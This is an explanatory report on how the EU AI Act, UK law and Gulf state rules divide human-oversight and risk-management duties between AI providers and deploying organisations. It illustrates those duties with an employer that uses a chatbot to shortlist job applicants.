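# How national AI laws assign organisational duties for human oversight and risk management

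## The EU, UK and Gulf rules and whom they bind

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) place duties on the companies that build AI systems and on the organisations that use them in their own work, such as a bank that scores loan applicants or a hospital that sorts patients by urgency. Lawmakers and regulators ask broadly similar things of these deploying organisations, whatever the local law calls them. A deploying organisation should have people oversee the system, assess the risks before relying on it, keep records, monitor its performance and report serious failures.

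Countries differ more in how binding their requirements are than in what they require. A court or regulator can enforce binding law against an organisation. Soft law consists of official principles, guidelines or frameworks that carry no penalty of their own, but a regulator may consult it when judging whether an organisation took proper care, and a public buyer may write it into a contract. The European Union has a binding statute devoted to AI. The United Kingdom relies on older statutes and existing regulators, and the Gulf states combine data protection statutes with a large body of soft law and a few binding rules for financial firms.

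Human oversight is the arrangement that lets people understand, monitor, override and stop an AI system. The overseer is the individual an organisation assigns to do this. The accountable person, who may be someone else, is the named individual or post-holder who must answer to a regulator for the organisation's use of AI. In a bank, the overseer might be a credit officer and the accountable person a director.

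### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) applies directly in every member state. Its requirements depend mostly on what the AI is used for. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview distinguishes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. The second level, high-risk systems, carries most of the Act's duties. Duties for limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, mainly concern transparency, so that people know they are dealing with a machine. All other systems, including spam filters and most video games, are minimal-risk and face few new obligations.

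An AI system is high-risk if it belongs to a use or product category that the Act lists as dangerous to health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III lists the uses, and the Commission's examples include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates credit. Annex I lists EU product safety laws. If a product covered by those laws needs an independent conformity check, an AI system that is the product or a safety component of it is high-risk. The Commission's example is AI in robot-assisted surgery.

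A listed use does not always make a system high-risk. A provider may conclude that its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must then document that assessment and register the system in an EU database. The Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement, but Parliament and the Council kept it in simplified form, according to the law firm Cooley. A buyer has reason to ask how the provider classified a product, because the buyer's own duties depend on the classification. The classification rules are still unclear enough that the Commission was consulting on draft guidelines in May 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a regulatory bulletin from the law firm Osborne Clarke.

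The Act divides responsibility between two main roles, the provider and the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines the provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges. The deployer is a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", other than for personal, non-professional purposes. A recruitment agency that buys a CV-sorting tool is a deployer. "Putting into service" includes supply for one's own use, so a bank that builds a credit-scoring system and runs it under its own name is both provider and deployer.

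Several other terms describe what passes between the two and the authorities:

- The instructions for use are the document in which a provider tells deployers what a system is for, where its limits lie and how to oversee it.
- Post-market monitoring is the provider's planned collection of data on how its system performs after sale, fed in part by deployers.
- A serious incident is a malfunction or event that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.
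- The market surveillance authority is the national body that enforces the Act on systems in use or on sale.
- A fundamental rights impact assessment is the assessment that certain deployers must make under Article 27 before first using a high-risk system.

The EU AI Act's list of definitions does not include human oversight, so the term's meaning has to come from Article 14, which sets out what people must be able to do with a high-risk system while it is running.

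The EU AI Act can bind organisations outside the EU. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers deployers located in the EU and providers that sell into it, wherever they are based. It also covers providers and deployers in other countries if "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". A firm in Dubai or London that ranks job applicants for an employer in Paris could therefore be a deployer under the Act even without an EU office. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and systems developed and used solely for scientific research. It also lets member states protect workers more strongly when their employers use AI.

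### The EU timetable after July 2026

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its high-risk rules were to apply only from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days before the first of those deadlines and postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

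The postponement covers the parts of the Act that classify high-risk systems, set requirements for their design and place duties on their providers and deployers. As of December 2026, the Act therefore does not yet require deployers to assign an overseer to a high-risk system. However, it already requires police forces to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they can get permission to use real-time facial recognition in public places.

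The European Union delayed the rules because technical standards, common specifications, other guidance and the national supervisory authorities were late, according to the preamble to the amending regulation. Keeping the old date would have put effective application at risk and raised costs more than the legislators thought justified. The standards matter because the Act states its requirements in general terms. A harmonised standard turns them into specifications, and the law presumes that a provider who follows the standard complies.

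The missing standards explain the delay for providers better than for deployers, because the preamble describes them as technical solutions for providers. There is still a practical case for delaying both groups' duties together, since a deployer has to work from the provider's instructions for use and would struggle to meet its own duties if the provider did not yet have to write them. The new dates are fixed and do not move automatically if the standards are late again.

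Other parts of the Act already apply. Eight of its nine bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the ninth, on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, since 2 December 2026. Rules for the makers of general-purpose AI models, the kind that underlie chatbots, have applied since 2 August 2025. Duties to disclose chatbots and deepfakes took effect on 2 August 2026, but providers of generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to their output.

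Deployers of AI systems at every level of risk must already take measures to support the "AI literacy" of staff who operate AI, meaning the skills and understanding to use it in an informed way. The original text required deployers to ensure, as far as they could, a sufficient level of literacy. The 2026 amendment softened this duty, and organisations need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

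The high-risk duties also do not cover many systems already in use. If a system was on the market before the relevant date, the Act applies to its operators, including deployers, only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The European Union applies this test to a type and model of system rather than to each copy. If a company lawfully sold the first copy of a recruitment tool in November 2027, an employer that bought the same tool in 2029, with its design unchanged, would not have to meet the high-risk duties.

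Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if that exemption would otherwise cover them. This date appears in the paragraph on systems that were already on the market, so the better reading is that a new system for a public authority must meet the ordinary dates of 2027 or 2028. Cooley, however, presents 2030 as an extended deadline for public-sector systems in general.

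The amending regulation also narrowed the product route. AI that only assists users, optimises performance or adds convenience no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Machinery no longer falls directly under the Act's high-risk regime. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

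### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has no general AI statute. In March 2023 the government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, with five principles for existing regulators to apply in their own fields:

- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a harmful decision and have it put right

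The principles in the UK's AI white paper are soft law, addressed to regulators rather than to the organisations that use AI. The government said in the white paper that it might later place a statutory duty on regulators to have due regard to the principles, but it has not legislated for one. The principles affect an organisation when a regulator builds them into its guidance or decisions.

The UK's binding duties come from data protection law and sector regulators. Data protection law, chiefly the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR) and the Data Protection Act 2018, binds organisations that process personal data, and so covers most AI that makes decisions about people. It requires organisations to complete a data protection impact assessment before processing personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk. Whether the risk is high depends on the particular processing,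 not on a fixed list like the one in the EU Act. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces this law, and Parliament revised its rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Sector regulators add their own requirements. For example, the Financial Conduct Authority supervises financial firms, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency supervises medical devices, whether or not they contain AI.

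The UK government has no general AI bill in its current programme. It set out the programme on 13 May 2026 in the King's Speech, which opens a session of Parliament and announces planned legislation, and in accompanying notes published as the Prime Minister's Office's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026). DLA Piper's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) notes the absence of a dedicated AI bill and concludes that the government has chosen to address AI through sector-specific reforms. *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*, from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reads the speech the same way.

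Two of the planned bills affect AI. The Police Reform Bill would create a legal framework for facial recognition by law enforcement. The Regulating for Growth Bill would let businesses test products, including AI, in controlled environments called sandboxes. Bacudo (2026) reports in *UK sets out Bill to speed AI regulation & sandboxes* that the bill would also give government departments new powers to revise or repeal regulations they consider outdated or burdensome. As described, neither bill would place a general duty of oversight or risk assessment on organisations that use AI.

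### The Gulf states

Data protection statutes are the main binding law on AI in the Gulf. In the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Al Tamimi & Company's *UAE establishes new federal authority for AI and data* identifies Federal Decree-Law No. 45 of 2021 as the principal federal statute on personal data. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in United Arab Emirates* also lists a cybercrime law and a 2018 law that allows temporary licences for innovative projects, including AI projects. Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law has been in force since September 2023. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* finds no AI-specific law in the kingdom and no announced process to enact one. Despite its title, a draft "AI Hub Law" of April 2025, which has not passed, dealt with foreign organisations that store data in Saudi Arabia under their own countries' laws. Qatar's personal data privacy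 statute, Law No. 13 of 2016, is older than the UAE and Saudi data protection laws.

Binding AI-specific rules come mostly from financial centres and one central bank. The Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC) is a business zone with its own civil and commercial law. Since 2023, its 2020 Data Protection Law has covered "autonomous and semi-autonomous systems", which include AI systems that process personal data. The Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM) is a similar zone with its own data protection regulations. An organisation's regulator therefore depends on where in the UAE it is located. Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026) names the UAE Data Office for the federal law, the Commissioner of Data Protection in the DIFC and the Office of Data Protection in the ADGM.

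Qatar's central bank issued an Artificial Intelligence Guideline in September 2024 which, despite its title, binds the financial firms that the bank licenses. The UAE's central bank and three other financial regulators published guidelines covering AI in 2021, but framed them as good practice.

Most of the Gulf's detailed expectations for AI are in soft law. The UAE's AI charter of June 2024, which Latham & Watkins describe as non-binding, contains 12 ethical principles. The Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA), the kingdom's main regulator for data and AI, has published a non-binding guideline on generative AI and, more recently, a National AI Risk Management Framework. According to Arab News' *Kingdom launches framework for responsible AI adoption* (2026), SDAIA launched the framework on 14 July 2026 to guide both government and private bodies, but Gowling WLG's *What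 Saudi Arabia's AI Risk Management Framework means for organisations* dates its publication to April. Under the framework, each risk is scored by probability and impact, then treated and monitored. *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026), by DGA Group, a consultancy that advises companies on Saudi policy, classes the framework as non-binding and predicts that binding rules will eventually follow. The kingdom's other drafts point the same way.

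The most important of those drafts is SDAIA's Responsible AI Policy. It would apply to government bodies, companies, non-profits and individuals who develop, use or publish AI applications in the kingdom, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority opened consultation*. DGA Group says the policy includes risk tiers, system registration and audits, which would bring it closer to the EU Act than anything now in force in Saudi Arabia. DGA Group's July 2026 table lists a public consultation from April to June but no date of issue, so the policy is best treated as a draft.

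The UAE may also change its approach. On 14 June 2026 it announced a Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data. Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026) explains that the authority will combine AI oversight, digital government and data regulation and report to the Cabinet. Al Tamimi & Company think the new rules could take the form of a comprehensive AI law, sector regulations, guidance or some mixture.

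Bahrain regulates AI that handles personal data mainly through its Personal Data Protection Law (Law No. 30 of 2018). Kuwait's communications regulator has issued a narrower data privacy regulation that binds the service providers the regulator licenses. Oman's Personal Data Protection Law, issued by Royal Decree 6/2022, has been in force since February 2023.

### Main instruments, as of December 2026

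| Instrument | Legal force | Whom it binds | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: bans and AI literacy | Binding | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025; ninth ban 2 December 2026 |
| EU AI Act: listed high-risk uses | Binding | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act: AI in regulated products | Binding | Providers and deployers | 2 August 2028 |
| UK five principles | Soft law | Nobody directly; addressed to regulators | March 2023 |
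| UK data protection law | Binding | Organisations processing personal data | 2018, revised 2025 |
| UAE Federal Decree-Law No. 45 of 2021 | Binding | Organisations processing personal data, outside zones with their own data law | January 2022 |
| DIFC data protection rules on autonomous systems | Binding in the zone | Organisations using such systems to process personal data | September 2023 |
| UAE AI charter | Soft law | Nobody | June 2024 |
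| Saudi Personal Data Protection Law | Binding | Organisations processing personal data | September 2023 |
| Saudi AI Risk Management Framework | Soft law | Nobody; addressed to government and private bodies | 2026 |
| Saudi Responsible AI Policy | Draft | Nobody yet | None set |
| Qatar Central Bank AI Guideline | Binding | Financial firms licensed by the bank | September 2024 |

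## How duties are divided between the supplier and the organisation using the system

The EU AI Act gives each duty for a high-risk system to the firm best placed to carry it out. The provider designs the system, so it must decide what the system is for, build in ways to oversee it and explain both to buyers. The deployer decides who works with the system and whose cases it is used on, so it must follow the provider's instructions and supply suitable staff and data. A supply contract signed in 2026 may still be running when the duties for listed high-risk uses start in December 2027, so buyers have reason to check which duties will be theirs.

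### What the provider decides and explains

The provider must first classify the system, before selling it or putting it into service. The classification depends on the system's "intended purpose", which Osborne Clarke's consolidated text defines as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions for use, sales materials and technical documentation. A buyer's private plans for the product do not affect the classification. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it for a listed purpose.

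Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), high-risk uses would count as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as suitable for a wide range of tasks and does not consistently exclude those uses, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. A provider therefore could not avoid the high-risk category by keeping the purpose vague, or by ruling out recruitment in its terms of service while its advertisements show recruiters using the product.

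Article 13 of the Act sets out what the provider of a high-risk system must tell deployers. The provider must design the system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately, and must supply instructions for use that are concise, complete, correct and clear. The instructions must cover:

- the intended purpose, and the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested
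- known or foreseeable circumstances, including misuse, that could create risks
- how well the system performs for particular groups of people, "when appropriate"
- what input data the system needs, also "when appropriate"
- the human oversight measures, including technical aids for interpreting the output
- the hardware the system needs, its expected lifetime and its maintenance
- how the deployer can collect, store and interpret the system's logs, where relevant

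An employer choosing a CV-sorting tool would want to know whether it is less accurate for older applicants or for people who trained abroad, but the Act leaves the provider some room to argue that this information was not appropriate to include.

### What the deployer must do with the instructions

Article 26(1), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires deployers to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to use a high-risk system according to its instructions. Giving staff the manual would probably not be enough, so an employer might switch off a function that the provider warns against using, or write the system's limits into its recruitment procedure.

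Under Article 26(4), the deployer must also ensure that input data are relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose, to the extent that it controls them. Input data are what the system processes to produce an output, such as the CVs in a recruitment round. Training data are separate, and the provider is responsible for them. An employer that uploads CVs controls the input, but an employer whose tool gathers candidates' profiles from a jobs website may control little of it.

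The duty to use "representative" input data is hard to apply literally, because an employer cannot choose its applicants to make a balanced sample. A workable reading is that the data should resemble what the provider designed the system to handle. For example, if the provider tested a tool only on CVs in English, an employer should not use it on CVs in Polish.

Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources and activities, but only in how it implements "the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". An employer can decide whether one recruiter or a panel reviews a ranking, but it cannot drop a review that the provider's instructions require. Article 26(2) separately requires the employer to assign suitable people to the task.

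The same paragraph preserves a deployer's duties under other EU and national laws, so an employer that followed the instructions perfectly could still face a discrimination claim from a rejected applicant.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

A deployer can lose its lighter set of duties. Article 25(1) treats a deployer, importer, distributor or other third party as the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

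1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service.
2. It makes a substantial modification to such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
3. It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not classified as high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

Rebranding is the easiest of these to recognise. In that case, the Act lets the firms assign the provider's duties differently by contract. For example, a bank that sells a credit-scoring tool under its own brand could leave those duties with the original developer.

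A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also either affect the system's compliance or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. A deployer that adjusts a setting within the range the provider assessed remains a deployer, but one that retrains a recruitment tool on its own past hiring decisions may not, because retraining could change the tool's accuracy or introduce bias.

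A change of purpose is harder to identify. The Act defines the intended purpose by what the provider has written, and a deployer cannot rewrite the provider's documents. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, concludes that an organisation that uses a general-purpose system in a high-risk area would "likely" change its purpose and so become the provider. However, the Act also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside the intended purpose that results from predictable human behaviour, and does not specify when misuse becomes a new purpose. A recruiter pasting two CVs into a chatbot once looks like misuse, but that description is much harder to defend when an employer makes the chatbot a regular step in hiring.

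The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that will explain all three situations in more detail. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists further planned guidelines on substantial modification.

### What the original provider must hand over

When a deployer becomes the provider, the original provider stops being the provider of that specific system but keeps some duties. Under Article 25(2) in its 2024 wording, it must cooperate closely with the new provider, make the necessary information available, and give the technical access and other help that the new provider can reasonably expect and needs to comply, particularly with the conformity assessment.

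Under an exception in the 2024 wording, an original provider does not have to hand over its documentation if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The Digital Omnibus on AI amended Article 25(2), so a firm should check the conditions in the amended Act before it relies on this exception or demands help.

Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and any firm that supplies a component, tool, service or model for it must agree in writing what information, technical access and other assistance the supplier will give. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms.

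The Act does not list the information that a supplier must share. Schnurr sees some value in that flexibility, but warns that suppliers may refuse to sell into high-risk fields such as medicine if the duty looks uncertain or excessive. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series in which Schnurr's paper appears, and large technology companies have an interest in a narrow duty. Still, sharing information can be difficult in practice, because a firm that buys a model through a cloud service may have no contract with the company that made the model, and so no direct way to ask it for information.

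### Human involvement and linked components in the draft guidelines

The Commission states in its draft guidelines that an organisation cannot avoid the high-risk rules by leaving the final decision to a person. As Arthur Cox explain, human involvement does not change a system's purpose or the area in which it is used, so it does not affect the classification. The Act requires human oversight once a system is classified as high-risk.

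McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* notes, however, that the type and degree of human involvement can help to show that a system performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, or merely improves work a person has already completed. The Act exempts some such systems. A tool that only converts CVs into a common format might qualify for an exemption, but one that scores them would not, even if a recruiter reads the scores carefully.

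The Commission also wants to prevent firms from splitting a high-risk system into parts that look harmless. If several AI systems work together and their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual, the Commission would assess the whole arrangement as a single system. It would treat AI agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose the same way. The CV converter would therefore lose its exemption if it fed its results into a scoring tool as part of one arrangement.

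The guidelines are not final. The Commission published the drafts on 19 May 2026. The consultation ran until 23 July, with formal adoption to follow, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. There is no sign of adoption since then. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported on 24 November that the Commission had issued a draft template for fundamental rights impact assessments, but did not mention final classification guidelines. The final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission is writing the guidelines partly for market surveillance authorities, so a firm that departs from them should be ready to explain why.

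### Example: an employer adapts a chatbot to rank applicants

Suppose an employer in Lyon licenses a general-purpose chatbot that runs on another company's language model. The employer writes a standing prompt that tells the chatbot to score each CV against the job description and list the best 20 applicants. It connects the chatbot to its applicant database but does not retrain the model. Recruiters then choose whom to interview from the list.

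Scoring and shortlisting job candidates is a high-risk use. The European Commission's *Employment* page lists automated job matching and ranking tools as an example. In another of its draft examples, a system that evaluates candidates does not qualify for the exemption for minor tasks, because its recommendations directly affect which candidates reach employers. The use remains high-risk even though recruiters make the final decision, and it would remain so if separate tools did the scoring and the shortlisting.

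Whether the employer is the deployer or the provider depends largely on how the chatbot company has described its product:

- **The company sells the chatbot for almost any task and does not consistently exclude recruitment.** Under the draft guidelines, the chatbot is already a high-risk system and the company is its provider. The employer is a deployer, unless it rebrands the chatbot or modifies it substantially.
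- **The company sells the chatbot only for customer service but does not forbid other uses.** The employer has probably changed the intended purpose and become the provider. Under the 2024 wording of Article 25(2), it can ask the company for information and technical help.
- **The company clearly forbids high-risk uses in all its materials.** The employer has probably become the provider here too, but the company does not have to hand over its documentation. The employer may also be in breach of its licence.

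The employer is worst off where the supplier forbids high-risk uses, because it then has all the provider's duties and the weakest claim to the supplier's help. An employer should therefore read the supplier's usage policy before using the system. The result is arguably fair, because a supplier that never agreed to serve recruiters should not have to document its product for them.

Even where the company markets its chatbot for any task, it and the employer could each plausibly name the other as the provider. The change-of-purpose rule covers systems that have "not been classified as high-risk". A company that should have classified its chatbot as high-risk, but did not, could argue that the employer made it high-risk. The employer would reply that the company's own marketing had already done so. Both arguments remain open until the Commission issues its guidelines on Article 25 or a court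 decides the point.

#### Duties that move to the employer

An employer that becomes the provider takes on the design duties in Articles 9 to 15. It must run a risk management system, govern the data used for any training and testing, write technical documentation, and make sure the system keeps logs. It must also prepare instructions for use, design the oversight measures, and test for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It also needs a quality management system and must complete a conformity assessment, which for recruitment it can do without an outside body. It must then register the system in the EU database, monitor it in service and report serious incidents.

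The employer is also still a deployer, so it has to assign overseers, manage the input data and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help make decisions about them.

These duties are heavy for a firm that mainly contributed a prompt, and technical standards offer little help so far. A briefing for the European Parliament, *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (Marcelin, 2026), found that only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had been published by October 2026, and it covers the provider's quality management system.

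The employer would also struggle to obtain the evidence it needs. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked through a similar case with the software and compliance teams of an Italian bank. Their system used another company's model, without further training, to extract information from CVs, score applicants and produce a shortlist. They turned Articles 9 to 15 into a checklist of questions for the system's provider and found that some answers depended on technical information held by the model's maker. Without that information, the provider may be unable to prove compliance and the deployer may struggle to oversee the system meaningfully. The study involved one bank and a simplified example, so it does not show how often suppliers withhold such information.

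In the Lyon example, there are two suppliers to ask, and the chatbot company may know little about the model inside its product. If the chatbot also searches the web for applicants, the websites it consults supply information too. Schnurr points out that the operator of such a site may not know that a high-risk system is using it, and leaves open whether Article 25(4) requires a written agreement with that operator.

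#### Duties that fall between the two firms

The opposite problem arises when the employer remains a deployer and the chatbot company, as provider, writes poor instructions. If the company writes only that "a person should review important results", it has probably breached Article 13, because the instructions are incomplete and unclear. But the employer can fully comply with them by having a recruiter glance at the list of 20 names.

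| Task | If the employer is the deployer | If the employer is the provider | What vague instructions can leave undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying the system | Chatbot company | Employer | Each firm assumes that the other has done it |
| Testing accuracy | Chatbot company, for the purpose it stated | Employer, for recruitment | Nobody tests the employer's prompt on CVs like those it receives |
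| Checking input data | Employer, as far as it controls them | Employer | Nobody establishes which languages or CV formats are unsuitable |
| Explaining the scores | Chatbot company | Employer | Recruiters do not know how much a five-point difference means |
| Designing the review | Chatbot company sets the measures; employer organises them | Employer | Recruiters never look at the applicants who missed the list |

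The most serious gap is in testing. Article 26 does not expressly require a deployer to test a system's accuracy before using it, or to ask for better instructions. The company must test its product for its stated purpose, but it has never seen this employer's prompt. A strong bias against applicants with career breaks could go unnoticed even if both firms took the steps they believed the Act required. The employer must monitor the system, which might reveal the bias later, but that duty also refers back to the instructions for use.

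A deployer has a weaker claim to information than a provider. The written agreement in Article 25(4) is between the provider of the high-risk system and its suppliers, so an employer that is only a deployer must rely on Article 13 and whatever it negotiates itself. Before signing a contract, it could ask for test results by group, a list of unsuitable inputs and an explanation of the scores.

### How UK and Saudi rules divide the work

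UK data protection law divides responsibility between the controller, which decides why and how to process personal data, and the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. If the employer were in Leeds, it would be the controller of its applicants' data, and a chatbot company that handled the CVs only for the employer would be its processor.

Under the UK GDPR, the supplier must follow the employer's documented instructions under a binding contract, whereas the EU AI Act requires the organisation using the system to follow the supplier's instructions. Roles can also change in the opposite direction from the Act, with the supplier taking on the employer's role as controller. A chatbot company that decided to use the CVs to train its own products would become a controller for that purpose, with a controller's full duties.

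The UK approach gives the employer less excuse for accepting a vague manual. As a controller, the employer may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of compliance, and it must be able to demonstrate its own compliance, so it has to question the supplier before handing over any CVs. EU employers have the same duties under the EU GDPR, alongside the AI Act. UK data protection law has no equivalent of Article 13 of the AI Act. A supplier whose software runs on the employer's own computers, and which never handles applicants' data, may be neither controller nor processor. The employer would then depend on its contract for an explanation of how the software works.

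Saudi Arabia's AI guidance distinguishes between developers, operators and users of AI. An employer that ran the ranking chatbot would be an operator on the ordinary meaning of those words, and perhaps also a user. The EU Act would call it a deployer in both roles. Separating operators from users could help where one company runs a system and another relies on its results. The kingdom's draft Responsible AI Policy has a category for publishers of AI applications instead of operators.

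Neither Saudi division of duties is legally binding yet. The kingdom's Personal Data Protection Law is binding, and like UK law it distinguishes controllers from processors. A Riyadh employer that used a chatbot to rank job applicants would therefore be responsible for their personal data as a controller, regardless of its label under the AI guidance.

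## Assigning people to oversee the system

The EU AI Act splits human oversight between the provider and the deployer. Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to choose those people and equip them for the job. Both duties start with the Act's other high-risk rules, in December 2027 at the earliest. Neither article places a duty on the individual overseer. A recruiter who misses a faulty ranking does not breach the Act, but an employer that gave the recruiter no training may be in breach.

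UK law has no general duty to appoint an overseer for an AI system. Its data protection rules apply to individual decisions, and give people extra rights when a decision about them involved no meaningful human input. In the Gulf, the United Arab Emirates announced a law on 8 December 2026 that requires human oversight of AI in the federal government, while Qatar relies mainly on non-binding guidelines.

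### What the system must let the overseer do

Article 14(1) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*). This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other design requirements. It therefore supplements good data and accuracy testing but cannot replace them. It must also cover reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as recruiters treating a score as the final decision.

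The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A CV-sorting tool might display the reasons for each score, and its instructions might require a second recruiter to read rejected applications. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The Act's preamble, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, adds that a system should, where appropriate, have built-in limits it cannot override. For example, a provider could prevent a recruitment tool from sending any rejection email until a person approves it.

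Article 14(4) lists five things that the design must enable the overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

| What the overseer must be able to do | Example for a CV-sorting tool |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected performance | The recruiter knows that the tool reads scanned CVs badly, and notices when scores fall sharply for one group |
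| Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | The screen shows the tool's error rate beside each score |
| Interpret the output correctly | The recruiter knows whether a score of 80 predicts good performance or only measures similarity to the job description |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The recruiter can move an applicant from 40th place onto the shortlist |
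| Intervene in the system or stop it safely | The recruiter can halt a ranking without losing applications or triggering rejections |

A provider can satisfy the provision on automation bias just by making overseers aware of the problem, but a person can know about the bias and still defer to the system's score.

Article 14(4) describes what the overseer must be able to do, but does not require them to approve every output. On its wording, a lender could let a credit-scoring system run automatically if a capable overseer watched it and could reverse its results. The lender might still need a person to check each case if the risk made that proportionate or data protection law required it.

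The provider's part of this arrangement may shrink for AI in regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (EUR-Lex, 2026) requires the Commission to adopt rules by 2 August 2027 that can limit specific requirements, including those in Article 14, where product safety law already gives equivalent protection. These rules cannot limit the requirements in Article 26. Medical device law could therefore govern the controls of an AI-assisted surgical robot, while the AI Act would still govern the hospital's choice of overseer.

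### Two people must confirm a biometric match

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by comparing their faces or other physical features with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

Suppose a stadium lawfully compares spectators' faces with a list of banned fans. Before a steward could turn away someone the system had flagged, two trained people would have to compare the images and separately verify the match. A supervisor who merely countersigned the steward's conclusion would not meet this requirement. The Act's preamble allows the person operating the system to be one of the two.

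The rule has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if two separate checks are disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border forces are among the most likely users of these systems, so the protection may be weakest where a mistaken match could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

Article 26(10) still provides some protection when systems identify people from recordings after the event. Police may not take a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on such a system's output. One officer's check might satisfy that rule, whereas Article 14(5) would require two people.

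The Act sets a minimum number of overseers only for biometric identification, where Article 14(5) expressly requires two people. This suggests that one can be enough elsewhere.

### Competence, training, authority and support

Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The Act defines none of these terms, so the interpretation below relies on their ordinary meaning.

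Competence is best understood as the ability to judge what the system is assessing. A recruiter who cannot evaluate an applicant without the score has no independent basis for disagreeing with it. A data scientist may understand a hospital's triage software well and still be unable to tell that it has ranked a sick patient too low.

Training covers the particular system being overseen. It naturally starts with the provider's instructions for use, but the employer will usually have to add its own material, such as whom to call when the scores look wrong and how to handle applications while the tool is out of use.

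An overseer has authority only if the organisation lets them act on their judgement. A recruiter who needs a director's permission to override a system's ranking probably lacks that authority. Recruiters may also lack it if their firm makes them justify every override in writing but lets them accept any score without comment, because agreeing is then always easier.

Support means that the overseer has enough time for each case, technical help, and managers who accept that oversight slows the work down. A trained recruiter who must review 400 rankings in a morning has little support, even if the job description says otherwise.

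An organisation may struggle to find one person with all four qualities. Senior managers have authority but seldom know how the software behaves, and the staff who use it every day may be unable to stop it. Several overseers can share the work, but the wording requires the people assigned to have these qualities, so a panel in which one member understood the tool and another held all the authority would be risky.

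The overseer must also be a natural person. The employer can use software to flag unusual scores, but cannot appoint a second AI system as the overseer or assign the job to a department without identifying someone in it. Article 26(2) does not require the overseer to be an employee, so a small firm could use a contractor if the contractor had real power to intervene.

### The weaker duty to support AI literacy

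Article 4 sets a separate AI literacy duty, which already applies to AI systems at every level of risk. Organisations once had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy "to their best extent", but since the 2026 amendment they only have to "take measures to support" its development.

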